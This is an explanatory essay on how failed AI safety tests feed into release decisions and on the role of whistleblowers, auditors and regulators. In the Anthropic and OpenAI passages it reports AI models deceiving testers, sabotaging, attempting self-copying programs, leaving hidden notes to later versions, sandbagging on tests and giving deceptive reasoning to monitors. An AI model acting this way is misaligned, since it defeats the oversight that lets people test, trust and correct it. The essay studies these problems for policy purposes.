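# Whistleblowing and AI safety testing: when failed tests change what companies release

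## How a test result reaches a release decision, and where it can be stopped

AI safety testing checks whether an AI system behaves in ways that could hurt people, ideally before the system is released to the public. The companies that build these systems do much of the testing themselves and hire outsiders for some of the rest. A bad result changes nothing until someone with authority over the product acts on it. If nobody does, an employee who knows about the result may decide to blow the whistle. Whistleblowing is when a current or former insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it.

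Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such result in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a document that reports how the company tested the model and the results. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, to test an early snapshot, a version saved partway through development. Apollo found that the snapshot would fairly readily deceive and sabotage when its instructions invited that kind of reasoning, and that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write self-copying malicious programs or left hidden notes for later versions of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It still advised Anthropic against deploying the snapshot, either to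 the public or inside the company.

A failed test is any result that falls short of a standard somebody set beforehand, or that the testers themselves give as a reason not to release, as Apollo did.

Apollo tested the model and sent Anthropic its findings with a recommendation. The findings largely matched what Anthropic's own staff had already seen. The release decision, whether to ship, delay, restrict or withdraw a system, then fell to whoever at Anthropic had the authority to make it. Anthropic changed the model and shipped the changed version. Its staff had discovered that they had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts (the top-level instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything). They did not think this was the whole cause of the behaviour, and they needed several different changes to training to reduce it.

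Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated testing, it believed the final model behaved roughly like others already on the market. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic got that advice from Apollo and then didn't hire Apollo again for the final version, but thought companies that admit no risks at all were far worse.

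### What can go wrong at each step

A company may never run a test, or may run one that is too limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies' safety teams facing internal pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. A New York Times report, carried in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), gives an example of time pressure, though it concerns the security around the tests, not their results. Two employees reportedly emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not securing its models well enough, and executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

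A thorough test can also examine the wrong version of a model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in when to test. Testers who get an early snapshot can influence how the company trains the model, but later changes may make their findings obsolete. If they wait for the finished product, they examine the version the public uses, but only after people have started using it.

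At the second step, somebody can soften the result without lying, for example by reporting an average that hides the worst category or by publishing a finding without the recommendation that came with it. Anthropic could have left out Apollo's advice but chose to publish it. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

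The third failure, which is probably common, is that the result stays with people who have no authority to make decisions. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, testers record each troubling exchange with its category and a severity rating. Staff then determine whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the example breaks it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. A new kind of finding, with no policy and so no obvious owner, could stall at this stage without anyone deciding to ignore it.

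Last, the decision-maker can read the result, understand it and ship regardless.

It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether a failed test stopped a release. In the New Mexico attorney general's lawsuit against Meta, New York University (NYU) professor Damon McCoy testified about an internal Meta report of 6 June 2025 on a chatbot product. According to *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot*, the system failed 66.8% of the time on scenarios of child sexual exploitation, 63.6% on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% on suicide and self-harm. Meta says it halted the release because of these tests, and Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) also treats the product as unreleased. NYU's notice, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, says Meta's chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time,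 which could describe either a released product or an abandoned one. The failure rates alone don't show whether the product was released. If Meta's account is right, the failed tests stopped the release, as they should have. If the product was released in that state, someone overruled the results or never saw them.

### Red-teaming, bias benchmarks, audits and safety claims

Meta's report came from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully so that the developer finds the faults before users do. In an early AI example, testers of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, got past its filter against sexually explicit pictures by using visual synonyms, which are innocent things that look like the forbidden one. OpenAI strengthened the filter before it released the system, so all four steps worked.

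Red-teaming suits faults that nobody has listed yet. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring a fault or skill that people already know to look for. A bias benchmark compares a system's errors or outputs across groups of people. Suppose a company plans to sell a model that screens job applications. A tester could give it the same 1,000 applications twice, changing only the names to suggest men the first time and women the second, and count how often the model recommends an interview. If it recommends 60% of the men and 54% of the women, the model has failed the test only if someone set a limit in advance and the gap exceeds it. Without a limit, the company can see the six-point gap and then decide that it is acceptable.

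Developers turn human red-teaming into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the ones human red-teamers had written, then used the larger set as an automated test. Ahmad and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, also acknowledge that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers. Without outside thresholds, the company that commissions the red-teaming also decides what counts as a finding.

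A safety claim is a developer's statement, public or internal, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic made one when it wrote that the final Claude Opus 4 behaved roughly in line with other deployed models. Developers base release decisions on claims like this, which are only as reliable as the tests that support them.

An audit is a structured check of a system or company against a standard, done by internal staff or outsiders. It can cover records, security and who signed what, as well as the model itself. Brundage and colleagues want outside audits of frontier developers, the companies whose systems are within about a year of the most capable. They describe an audit as combining evaluation, which measures how a system or company behaves, with verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did something close to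 verification when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of an internal team's critique, along with the evidence it had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 stayed below one of the company's own danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm certain assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on.

### Who the testers answer to

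How much to trust any of these tests depends on who chooses, pays, instructs and can dismiss the testers, who sees the results, and who must act on them.

Internal testers can see nearly everything and start early, but they are employees, and the developer controls their pay, promotion and access to the people who decide. Contracted testers such as Apollo work for another organisation, but the developer picks them and typically decides which version they see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Fully independent testers take neither money nor instructions from the developer and publish what they like, but they have less access. They mostly work with products already on sale, so their findings can get a system fixed or withdrawn but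 usually arrive too late to stop a launch.

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, have tested models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed. They had access to the models and did not depend on the developers' fees, a combination that is still unusual.

### Reports, disclosures, leaks and disagreements

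When a result stalls or a manager overrules it, the people who know are mostly insiders. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a paper that argues for a new US law, sorts whistleblowing by whether it goes to the employer, a government body or the public, usually through the press. An internal report goes to the employer, through a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board. The emails from the two OpenAI employees were internal reports. An external disclosure goes to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Either can bring retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or other harm that the employer imposes because the person spoke up. How much the law protects the person depends heavily on who receives the report.

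Disclosing a company secret is whistleblowing only if it warns someone of a danger. An engineer who sells a training method to a rival has merely leaked it, as has a manager who tips off a reporter to build excitement about a product launch. This distinction is easier to apply in practice than companies sometimes suggest. Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret, even when the test method is, so an insider can often report the finding without revealing the method.

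*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was outrunning human control of it. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders believed the problem was fixable and others wanted training to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may hold back releases even at a cost. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

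Some of that looks like whistleblowing. Sources reportedly said that the most advanced internal models give deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors, which is a specific danger that outsiders could not have observed. The view that companies should stop training new models is an opinion about what to do, and people with no inside knowledge hold it too. A workable test is whether the person passes on a fact about wrongdoing or danger that the recipient lacked and might act on. Many real cases will mix such facts with opinion.

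Does a failed test change the release decision, and if it does not, does whistleblowing change it? These questions are difficult to answer separately, as OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, attributes the decision to internal tests that the model did not pass, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers voiced. Both explanations are probably true, and nobody outside the company can say whether the scores would have been enough to stop the release if the researchers had kept quiet.

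### When overruling a test is reasonable

Tests are sometimes wrong, so overruling one is not always a scandal. Apollo's test had features that could have exaggerated the danger. Most of its scenarios told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", none used the ordinary instruction to be helpful and honest, and some involved toy names like "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic said this left the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it took the result seriously because the jump from its earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was so large.

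Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo found the snapshot capable of sandbagging when it learned that a high score would get it withdrawn. Anthropic searched 414 transcripts of the final model for signs that it suspected a test and found five possible cases.

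An unsafe product can reach the market because a test passed a system that should have failed, or because the company ignored a correct failing result. Better tests help only with the first problem. Whistleblowing mainly addresses the second, but an employee can sincerely report an ignored failure that was really a false alarm.

Even with a good test, most failures can be false alarms. In an invented example, one candidate model in twenty has a serious fault, and the test flags 90% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 50 are faulty, and 45 of those fail the test. The other 950 are sound, but 95 of them fail too. Of the 140 models that fail, only 45, or about 32%, are faulty.

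Whether a company should act on a failed test depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged model is really faulty, *L* the harm from shipping a faulty model, and *C* the harm from a delay long enough to fix it. A delay does harm because users go without something useful, staff spend time on repairs, and a less careful competitor may ship first. Holding the model back is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. With *p* at 0.32, *L* must be more than about three times *C*. A serious enough fault can therefore justify a delay even though about two in three flags are wrong, but shipping may well be right if the fault is an occasional rude answer.

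Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of the Astra decision that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. The company making that trade-off bears most of *C*, while much of *L* can fall on other people, which Brundage and colleagues call a structural conflict of interest. Suppose the company expects to bear a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. It will then hold the model back only when the harm is more than about 31 times the cost of delay. If the harm is between three and 31 times that cost, releasing the model is better for the company but worse for everyone taken together, even if its managers read the test correctly and get the arithmetic right.

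## Theory: when the threat of disclosure changes a company's decision

An insider who might expose a failed test gives a company a reason to hold back a product it would otherwise release. A simple model with invented numbers shows how strong that reason has to be to change the company's decision.

Suppose a firm has a product that failed a safety test. Releasing it would earn the firm *G*. There is a chance *h* that the product causes harm, which would cost the firm *L* in lawsuits and lost customers. (*L* here covers only the firm's own loss, not everybody's.) There is also a chance *q* that word gets out that the firm ignored the test, and then the firm loses a further *F*. A firm that cares only about money ships the product if

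*G* > *hL* + *qF*

If *G* is $100 million, *h* is 5%, *L* is $200 million and *F* is $400 million, the expected cost of harm is $10 million, which wouldn't stop the release on its own. The company cancels the release only if the expected cost of exposure is more than $90 million, which happens when *q* is above 22.5%.

The size of *F* matters just as much. If exposure costs $200 million, *q* has to exceed 45% to deter the firm from shipping. If it costs less than $90 million, the firm ships even when it knows it will be exposed. *F* may well be small for an AI company, because releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy may break no law, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out. The company would then face embarrassment and perhaps lose some customers and staff, but it would pay no fine.

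The probability *q* is usually lower than the chance that somebody blows the whistle. Somebody has to know about the failure and be willing to report it, and then whoever receives the report has to believe it and act on it.

### Why a firm may prefer not to test

So far the firm has already run the test. It could have chosen not to.

Suppose 30% of products are faulty, the firm has no way to fix them, and sound products cause no harm. The test is free and always right, and *q* is 50%. A firm that tests will hold back its failures, since *q* is well above 22.5%. It earns $100 million on each of the 70% of products that pass and nothing on the rest, an average of $70 million. A firm that ships without testing has no failed test for anyone to expose. It earns $100 million on each product and loses an average of $3 million to harm (30% × 5% × $200 million), which leaves $97 million.

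The threat of disclosure stops the firm from shipping a known failure, but also gives it a $27 million incentive not to test. Lowering *q* doesn't help. If *q* is so low that the firm would ship its failures anyway, the test only creates something to expose.

The firm will test only if skipping the test costs it more than $27 million on average. If a regulator notices one missing test in three, the fine therefore has to exceed $81 million. Customers could impose the cost instead by refusing to buy untested products, or courts could impose it by raising the firm's liability for harm. If that liability were $2 billion instead of $200 million, shipping untested would yield the same $70 million as testing, and any higher liability would make testing the better choice.

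If repairs are cheap enough, a firm will test even without a penalty. When repairing a faulty product costs $5 million, a firm that tests and repairs earns an average of $98.5 million, compared with $97 million if it doesn't test. Testing stops paying for itself when the repair costs more than $10 million, the expected cost of harm from one faulty product. At a repair cost of $40 million, the firm earns $88 million by testing and still prefers not to test, but a penalty of just over $9 million is now enough to change its decision. The threat of disclosure also makes a firm that has already tested willing to pay more for repairs. It will spend up to $10 million on a fix if there is no chance of exposure, and up to $90 million if *q* is 20%.

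*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses a fuller version of this problem for consumer products. In the model, each firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has bad results or hasn't tested, so they lower their opinion of its product only somewhat. If the law requires firms to disclose whatever they find, a test is worth less to them, and fewer of them test. Either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes every test result public but reduces the number of tests.

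A likely whistleblower moves a firm from the voluntary disclosure rule towards the compulsory one, because the firm can no longer count on a failed test staying secret. The invented model is harsher on the firm than Polinsky and Shavell's, since passing the test earns it nothing extra. If buyers valued the reassurance enough to pay about $39 million more for each product that passed, that would close the gap.

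Economists disagree somewhat about how much the lost testing matters. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who may stay silent gather more information than is socially desirable, because they can profit from information that benefits nobody else. He also concluded that compulsory disclosure is desirable for these sellers. Polinsky and Shavell would generally expect too little testing, because a firm can't charge its customers the full value of safety information. The second view seems closer to the truth for AI safety tests, at least when somebody can use the result to prevent harm.

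Polinsky and Shavell also find that the disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation have no use for the information. This finding is less reassuring for AI, because a model can hurt people who never bought it, and a large enough harm could bankrupt the developer before it had paid everyone.

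Governments can respond by making testing compulsory, as some audit laws do. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure too. But in practice regulators know too little to specify every useful test. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but they needn't check whether the smoke is poisonous. An AI developer could likewise run every test on an official list and never look for a fault the list leaves out.

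The same argument applies to written records. A firm that must test can still share the results by word of mouth, and an employee's claims are easier to dismiss without a document. Suppose that this cuts *q* from 50% to 20%. The firm then earns $73 million on average if it tests and ships everything, and $70 million if it tests and holds back the failures. Under a law that required tests but not records, the firm would therefore test the product and release it even if it failed.

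### Who knows, who leaves and who speaks

An employee who learns of an ignored failure can also quit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman put leaving and complaining into one framework. He called leaving "exit", as when an employee resigns or a customer switches brands. "Voice" is any attempt to change a bad situation, even grumbling, so it includes both internal reports and external disclosures. Voice is usually harder than exit, and people are more willing to use it when they expect to have influence. Hirschman also thought that exit often weakens voice, and that loyalty gives voice a chance to work by delaying exit.

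In the shipping model, resignations can lower *q*. Suppose ten people know about a failed test and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 40%, and the firm holds the product back. If six resign and say nothing, the chance falls to 19%, and the firm ships. The real fall could be steeper, because the people who resign over a safety failure are probably those who were most likely to report it. But former employees can no longer be fired, so they may find it easier to talk. Outsiders may also take a wave of resignations as a warning.

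The firm can get the same drop without losing anybody by telling only four people from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses whistleblowers as one way to detect treaty breaches, and proposes training and financial rewards to encourage them. The paper expresses doubt that these measures would overcome a major effort to compartmentalise the work and cultivate loyal staff.

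Loyalty is an obstacle in that account but a help in Hirschman's. Both views are plausible, since a loyal employee may stay and argue with managers for months but refuse to call a regulator. Loyalty probably makes internal reports more likely and external disclosures less likely.

Internal and external reporting also depend on each other. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an approach that puts internal reporting first but treats external reporting as reasonable when the company doesn't respond. An employer who knows this has a reason to listen. Suppose that ignoring an internal report raises *q* from 10% to 30%, because the employee is now likely to report externally. With the numbers above, shipping the failed product goes from an expected gain of $50 million to an expected loss of $30 million. The internal report can therefore change the decision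 even if the employee never reports externally.

Whistleblowers do seem to escalate in this way. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that half of the whistleblowers in their sample first reported to someone outside their organization, while over 80% of last reports went outside. They drew the cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample probably misses people whose managers fixed the problem quietly.

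### Retaliation and reports that nobody can verify

In the same sample, employers retaliated in 57–67% of cases, so an employee has good reason to take a threat of retaliation seriously. The natural remedy, having a regulator act on every report, can make the threat more effective.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, studied a game with three players. The first may misbehave, the second observes this and may report it, and the third decides whether to intervene but can't verify the report. The first player can credibly threaten to retaliate against the observer if the third intervenes. The more closely interventions follow reports, the more an intervention reveals about whether the observer reported, and the easier it is to use the threat to deter reporting. If the third player responds too readily to reports, the observer stops making them.

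Suppose a regulator inspects a company whenever an employee reports it and never otherwise, and the company threatens to punish the employee if inspectors arrive. Reporting then raises the employee's chance of punishment from zero to 100%. If the regulator instead inspects after only 80% of reports, and also inspects 30% of the companies that nobody has reported, reporting raises the chance of punishment from 30% to 80%, which is half as large an increase. The threat also becomes a greater burden on the company, which would sometimes have to punish employees who had kept quiet.

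If nobody dares to report under the first policy and 40% of employees report under the second, the share of offending companies that inspectors visit rises from zero to 50% (40% × 80% + 60% × 30%). If inspections always uncover the offence, *q* rises by the same amount. Under the second policy, the regulator has to leave one report in five uninvestigated and spend money inspecting companies that nobody has accused. It also has to commit to this in advance, because it will want to act on any credible report it receives.

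Random inspections would protect a whistleblower less at an AI company where only two people had seen the failed test, because managers might know who had talked no matter what the regulator did.

Harsher penalties can also make reports less reliable. In the shipping model, a larger *F* always makes the firm more cautious, but that model holds *q* fixed as *F* rises. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who may abuse several potential victims, each of whom decides whether to report. When the punishment is large compared with the benefit of the crime, abusing one victim makes the abuser less inclined to abuse another. But each potential victim is more willing to report if others will report too. The reports then become a poor guide to what happened, and crime stays common. One remedy the paper proposes is a smaller punishment.

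Pei and Strulovici's problem probably applies only in part to a failed AI test. It arises because one victim's experience makes another's less likely, whereas employees who have all read the same test result know the same thing. But those employees may still wait for each other to speak first.

### How far to believe a report

Even an honest regulator with no fear of tipping off the company has to decide which reports deserve an investigation. Bayes' rule, which tells us how to update a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the chance that a report is true:

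P(hiding, given a report) = P(report, given hiding) × P(hiding) ÷ P(report)

Suppose 10% of firms hide failed tests. Staff file a report at 40% of those firms. They also file one at 5% of the other firms, because they misunderstood something or have a grudge. Out of 1,000 firms, 100 are hiding a failure and produce 40 reports. The other 900 produce 45. So 40 of the 85 reports, or 47%, are true.

Now suppose a new law protects anyone who reports, and the rates rise to 60% and 15%. The regulator gets 60 true reports and 135 false ones, so the chance that a report is true falls to 31%. More guilty firms face a report, but each report is weaker evidence because false reports tripled while true ones rose by half. If the law had raised only the first rate, the chance that a report is true would have risen to 57%.

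The law in this example helps only if the regulator can afford enough investigations. If it can investigate all 195 reports, it catches 60 firms, up from 40. If it can still pay for only 85 investigations and picks them at random, it catches about 26. The chance of exposure for a firm that hides a failure then falls from 40% to 26%, not far above the 22.5% at which the firm in the shipping model starts to release failed products.

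Protecting whistleblowers can attract false reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) models an employer who may misbehave, an employee who may report it and a prosecutor who may investigate. Under protection, the employer can't dismiss an employee who has filed a report, so an unproductive employee who expects to lose the job has a reason to file one, true or not. Laws often require only a reasonable belief that something is wrong, and an outsider may struggle to tell a reasonable mistake from a fabrication.

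The model assumes that the prosecutor investigates every report, so it predicts that whistleblower protection improves both detection and deterrence. In the laboratory, prosecutors responded less to reports once protection was available, and the predicted improvements did not appear.

It's hard to say how common false reports are. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that the US Labor Department's safety agency dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but an agency can dismiss a complaint for lack of evidence, or on a technicality, when the employee was right. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers in their sample acted partly for moral reasons, but the sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how common false reports are either. Motives still matter for policy, because protection will make reports more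 credible if it mainly encourages conscientious people to come forward and less credible if it mainly attracts people trying to save their jobs.

### Models of AI developers and the media

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI developers under media scrutiny, with no regulator. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategy has been most successful. Developers make either safe or unsafe products, and safe ones cost more to make. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose more than that from adopting an unsafe one. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free outlet that guesses at random, or pay for a reliable outlet that is usually right about whether a developer is safe.

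In one of their settings, a developer earns 0.4 units from each adoption, safety costs 0.2, and the reliable outlet is right 90% of the time. People who follow that outlet adopt 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, so making a safe product earns the developer an extra 0.32 units from each of them and nothing extra from anyone else. These payoffs imply that safety is profitable only while more than 62.5% of users follow the reliable outlet. If the outlet's accuracy fell to 75%, safety would never be profitable, even if every user followed the outlet.

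Good behaviour in this model also tends not to last. When most products are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then exploit them, which makes the reliable outlet worth paying for again. In other runs, every developer ends up unsafe and every user refuses to adopt. Of 1,172,286 different starting mixes of strategies, 38.6% ended in this collapse. That figure may overstate the risk of collapse, since simulated populations in which players occasionally tried a new strategy at random consistently escaped it.

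*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, models why the media would investigate. It includes regulators and treats commentators as players with their own interests. A commentator gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses it from a wrong one. Investigating costs money but guarantees the right answer. Under the model's payoffs, investigating is worthwhile only if its cost is less than the chance of being wrong without it, multiplied by the reputation at stake (the gain from being right plus the loss from being wrong). If no users follow the recommendations, investigating is never worthwhile.

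The outcome also depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they expose unsafe developers directly, users avoid the unsafe products, and a diligent regulator spends money without catching anyone. If they investigate the regulators, users adopt products only where the regulator is diligent, so regulators gain from diligence. A developer facing a diligent regulator is then better off being safe whenever the punishment exceeds the cost of safety.

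Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to the person using the product, so their model can't represent biased decisions that hurt other people. It also assumes that media outlets have no political or commercial slant. More importantly for whistleblowing, neither model includes an employee who knows about a failed test and has to decide whether to speak up. A tip from an employee could make an investigation cheaper and more accurate, which are two of the conditions for safe development in these models. But an employee, unlike a newspaper, can be fired by the developer. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, so the theory of how insiders affect AI developers still comes mostly from models of corporate fraud and other crimes.

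## Controlled experiments on auditors and whistleblowers

In the shipping model, the firm already has a failed test and worries about who might expose it. But a tester paid by the firm may never record the failure. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how often this happened at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and what changed when somebody else chose and paid the tester.

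### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required the state's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm can't keep the same client for more than three years running, and it can lose its licence for filing false reports.

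Everyone involved nevertheless told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

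The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 small and medium-sized factories. Nothing changed for 240 of them. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233, which had to accept the choice, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

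Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some of the unchanged factories without warning the auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Many of the invented figures were just under the limit, which would presumably attract less attention from the regulator than a violation.

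Under the new arrangement, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The auditors still weren't fully honest. They put 39% of the factories in the suspicious band for particulates, but the back-checks found only 14% there.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The firms reported more violations when the factory wasn't paying them, which suggests that the scheme didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

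Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread). Most of the difference came from cleaner wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference was due to a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

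The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator treated them most harshly. When its own inspectors found a factory less than 50% over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest test results seem to have changed what factories did mainly where punishment was likely.

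The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because the researchers introduced nearly all of it at once. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can pocket the money or share it with the factory. Even with checks, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient if factories choose them. An industry that adopted only central funding couldn't count on the same result.

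### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI audits

AI developers usually choose and pay their outside evaluators, much as the factories did with their auditors. The evaluators have the same reason to be agreeable, because they want to be hired again. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters or run its boiler more gently for the day. A model may similarly behave better when it recognises a test. Unannounced back-checks made this harder for factories, but surprise tests wouldn't help with a model that can recognise a test from its content.

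The biggest difference from AI testing is that pollution has an agreed measure. Two technicians who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get about the same number, and the law sets the limit. Two honest teams testing a model for deception might write different scenarios and get very different failure rates, even if neither made a mistake. A bonus for matching a second team's results could therefore reward AI auditors for conformity rather than accuracy.

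Back-checks would work better for a bias benchmark with fixed questions and a fixed scoring rule. A saved model is easier to retest than a chimney in one respect, because it doesn't change between tests. But the second tester needs the same version, and the developer controls access to it.

The Gujarat regulator could also punish polluters, and had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment. If AI audits became as honest as the reformed ones in Gujarat but nobody penalised a bad result, the reports would improve but the release decisions might not.

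### Protecting whistleblowers in the laboratory

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who did not work for the factories they audited, employees can lose their jobs for reporting a violation. The obvious remedy is to stop employers from dismissing them. Mechtenberg and colleagues tested this remedy with 648 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg.

Participants played 30 rounds in groups of four, as an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander, and changed groups after each round. The employer could gain 50 points by choosing an option that made the bystander lose 70. The employee could ask the prosecutor to investigate, and an employer who was caught was fined 60. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who lost a wage of 40. The instructions avoided loaded words and called the two options "circle" and "triangle", but mentioned a law against choosing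 the triangle.

In each round, the employee was randomly either more or less productive than the replacement the employer could hire. Less productive employees could therefore expect to be dismissed unless filing a report protected them. Of the 240 people in the main comparison, half played without protection and half played under a rule that employers could not dismiss anyone who had filed a report.

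| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported misbehaviour | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who reported misbehaviour | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
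| Misbehaviour that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection produced many more true reports, yet a larger share of the misbehaviour escaped detection. The prosecutors' payoffs help explain this. A prosecutor lost 10 points for investigating a guilty employer, 20 for investigating an innocent one, 20 for ignoring a guilty one, and none for ignoring an innocent one. Investigating was therefore worthwhile only if a report had more than a two-thirds chance of being true. That chance was just above two-thirds without protection and clearly below it with protection.

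False reports can't fully explain why prosecutors investigated less often when employees were protected. In another version of the game, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misbehaviour, so a false report couldn't save anyone's job. In this version, 76% of reports were true, a higher share than in the game without protection, yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports, compared with 93% when nobody had protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how credible protected whistleblowers are. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the work, attributed more of the drop to false reports.

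The two explanations call for different remedies. If false reports are the problem, the law could demand more proof before it protects anyone. If investigators are too suspicious, it might be enough to show them how often past reports turned out to be true. Demanding proof has a serious drawback outside the laboratory, where confirmation can take years. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal of a geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer, and she won only at the European Court of Human Rights.

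Some retaliation in the experiment also made no financial sense. Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who had reported, even though the replacement was worth less to them, compared with only 1% of the productive employees who had kept quiet.

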